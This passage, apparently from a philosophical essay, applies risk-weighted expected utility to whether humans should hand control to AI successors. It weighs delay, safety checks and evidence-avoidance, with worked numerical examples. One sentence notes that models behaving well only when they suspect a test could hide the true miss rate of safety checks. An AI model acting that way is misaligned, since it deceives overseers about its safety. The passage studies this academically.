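That unity is hard to assume for a civilisation. The people who plan a handover and those who face the choice may belong to different governments or generations, and the later group may see no reason to follow a plan it considers too risky. Sophisticated choice is the more realistic model unless laws or treaties can bind later decision-makers. But an agreement strong enough to force a handover might also stop those decision-makers from acting on new evidence that the successors are dangerous.

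Even without a change of mind, anyone using REU has to look ahead. Buchak discusses an example by the philosopher James Joyce in which Jacob, with k = 2, meets two bookmakers. The first charges 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if an event with a 30 percent chance occurs. The second will pay him 50 cents to take the opposite side of the same bet. Jacob values the first bet at 9 cents and wants at least 51 cents to accept the second, so if he considers them separately he rejects both, even though accepting both would guarantee him a profit of 40 cents. Buchak answers that he should compare whole plans and accept both, provided he knows that the second offer is coming. Whole plans should also be compared when transferring power to AIs in many small steps, since an early step may be worth taking only because of what can follow it.

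### When free information makes things worse

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can't lower the expected utility of a decision, provided we are certain to revise our beliefs correctly. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) calls a result of this kind the Value of Information Theorem. The theorem holds because, whatever we learn, we can still choose the option we would have chosen without the information, and we will switch only if another option now has higher expected utility. The expected utility of getting the information is the average over everything we might learn, so it can't be lower than that of deciding without it.

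The last step fails under REU, because a plan's score isn't the average of the scores its later choices will have. Suppose human control is certain to be worth 30, while a handover has a 55 percent chance of a great future worth 100 and a 45 percent chance of a suffering-filled one worth −100. A free test of the successors is equally likely to give a good or a bad result. A good result raises the chance of a great future to 82 percent, and a bad one lowers it to 28 percent.

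At k = 2, someone without the test keeps humans in charge, for a score of 30. After a good result the handover scores 34.5, so they would hand over. Seen from beforehand, taking the test means a 9 percent chance of the suffering-filled future, a 50 percent chance of the modest one and a 41 percent chance of the great one:

−100 + 0.91² × 130 + 0.41² × 70 = 19.4

This is well below 30, so a sophisticated chooser should refuse the test. A risk-neutral person should take it, since it raises expected utility from 30 to 47.

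Whether the person should want to take the test depends on how reliable a good result is. If successors who pass have less than about an 81 percent chance of producing a great future, the person will ignore the result and lose nothing by taking the test. Above about 89 percent, the person should want to take it. Between those figures, the person would act on a good result but would rather not see the result at all.

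In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak defends such refusals, arguing that declining evidence can be rational when the possible gains don't make up for the risk that it will mislead. Her argument is somewhat persuasive here, because the person faces no chance of a terrible future without the test and some chance with it. But after a good result the same person would accept twice that chance, since 18 percent of successors who pass would produce a suffering-filled future. Campbell-Moore and Salow go further in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019), arguing that if Buchak's kind of risk aversion is rational, avoiding evidence can be a commendable way to form good beliefs. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has a reason to doubt REU.

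A resolute chooser avoids the loss, because they can take the test and stick to human control whatever the result. More generally, free information can't lower a resolute chooser's score, since they can always plan to ignore it. They may still gain nothing from it, as in this example.

### Two planets

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a case with two inhabited planets, ours and one nearby, in which waiting brings a new power as well as new information. There is a 70 percent chance that every civilisation becomes a utopia and a 30 percent chance that every one becomes a dystopia. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0, and the two planets' values are added together. At k = 2, one planet's prospects score −100 + 0.70² × 200 = −2, so someone this risk-averse would rather see it extinct.

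We can end civilisation on our planet now, or wait to see whether we develop the technology to reach the other planet. The technology has an even chance of proving feasible. If it does, we will end civilisation on both planets. Otherwise, we will end it only on ours.

| Policy | Possible totals | Score at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| End both civilisations now, if that were possible | 0 for certain | 0 |
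| End ours now | −100 (30%), 100 (70%) | −2 |
| Leave both alone | −200 (30%), 200 (70%) | −4 |
| Wait, then end both or only ours | −100 (15%), 0 (50%), 100 (35%) | −15.5 |

Waiting halves the chance of a dystopia on the other planet and replaces a gamble we consider bad with something we consider better. Yet it scores far below ending our civilisation now, because the new middle outcome takes more weight from the utopia, which falls from 0.49 to about 0.12, than from the dystopia, which falls from 0.51 to about 0.28.

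Kowalczyk and Venkatesh consider this case harder to explain away than the earlier test, where the evidence could be misleading, because here we will know for certain whether the technology works. They leave open whether the case is a strong reason to give up REU. A resolute chooser could again avoid the loss by waiting and never using the technology, but that would mean leaving the other planet to a fate the chooser would rather prevent.

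The trouble arises because waiting gives an even chance of two situations that score −2 and 0, and this mixture scores less than either. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, criticise REU for violating an axiom called Betweenness, which requires that if we are indifferent between two options, we are also indifferent between either of them and a random choice between the two. If the chance of utopia in the example were about 70.7 percent, a planet's prospects would score exactly 0, the same as extinction, but a coin flip between the two would score −14.6. Doody, in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking*, notes the odd result that someone torn between two equally good options may have to avoid deciding by coin flip. The same thing happens in the earlier gamble, where certain extinction scored higher than survival, but a slightly higher chance of extinction lowered the score.

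Betweenness is a weaker requirement than independence, so someone can accept the Allais choices and still object to this. We can also be cautious without having this problem. Suppose we follow EU but think a dystopia is three times as bad as a utopia is good. One planet's prospects are then worth 0.70 × 100 − 0.30 × 300 = −20, and waiting is worth −10. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh make the same distinction between a concern to avoid great suffering, which gives us a reason to stay around in case we can prevent it elsewhere, and a concern to avoid great risks, which can remove that reason.

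### What is left of the argument for delay?

A familiar argument for postponing a handover is that humans can still hand over power later but may be unable to take it back. In the meantime they can study the successors and perhaps make them safer. Under EU, only the losses from the delay can count against waiting, but under REU the chance to learn and then choose can count against it too.

To see when it does, take the two-tail model at k = 2, with a 10 percent chance that human control ends in suffering. Suppose there is an even chance that research will produce safer successors. Their tail would be 15 percent instead of 25, with the other two outcomes in their original proportions. Handing over to them would score 11.1, against 5.3 for human control, so people would hand over if the research succeeded and keep control if it failed. The table compares this policy with others. The checks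 in its last two rows raise no false alarms and give no information about how human control would go.

| Policy | Expected utility | REU, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | 30 | −13.5 |
| Keep humans in charge permanently | 17 | 5.3 |
| Wait for an even chance of safer successors | 32.2 | 0.8 |
| Wait for a check that misses 60 percent of suffering-filled handovers | 41.7 | 4.0 |
| Wait for a check that misses none | 59.3 | 34.3 |

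Waiting for safer successors scores higher than handing over now but lower than keeping humans in charge permanently. A sophisticated chooser should therefore prefer a permanent ban on handovers to a pause for research, even though they would welcome a handover if the research succeeded. They would drop their objection to the pause only if the research could cut the tail to about 11 percent, but once safer successors existed they would accept a handover with a tail of up to about 17 percent. This advice is strange because it makes the chance of getting an option they would prefer a reason to rule that option out. Doubt that later decision-makers would judge the successors honestly would probably be a better argument for a permanent ban.

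The argument for delay still works when waiting is certain to reveal a bad successor. Such a delay changes the result only where handing over now would have led to a suffering-filled future, and human control can't be worse than that. Delay is at least as good as handing over now under every risk function, because it never lowers the chance of doing at least a given amount of good. In this model, it is also better than a permanent ban, scoring 34.3 against 5.3 at k = 2 and about 24 against −1 at k = 2.585.

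At k = 2, waiting for the check scores higher than permanent human control as long as it misses fewer than about 57 percent of the handovers that would lead to a suffering-filled future. If it misses between 57 and 63 percent, people would act on an all-clear but should prefer not to run the check. Above 63 percent, they would ignore the all-clear and keep humans in charge. REU can therefore favor waiting for research that catches dangerous successors even if it misses many of them, though models that behave well only when they suspect a test could make the real miss rate hard to estimate.

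These figures assume that waiting is safe, but something could go terribly wrong before anyone decides. The check would come too late to help in that case, so this risk lowers the whole score for waiting. With a perfect check, waiting would still be better than handing over immediately unless the delay had more than about a 20 percent chance of ending in a suffering-filled future.
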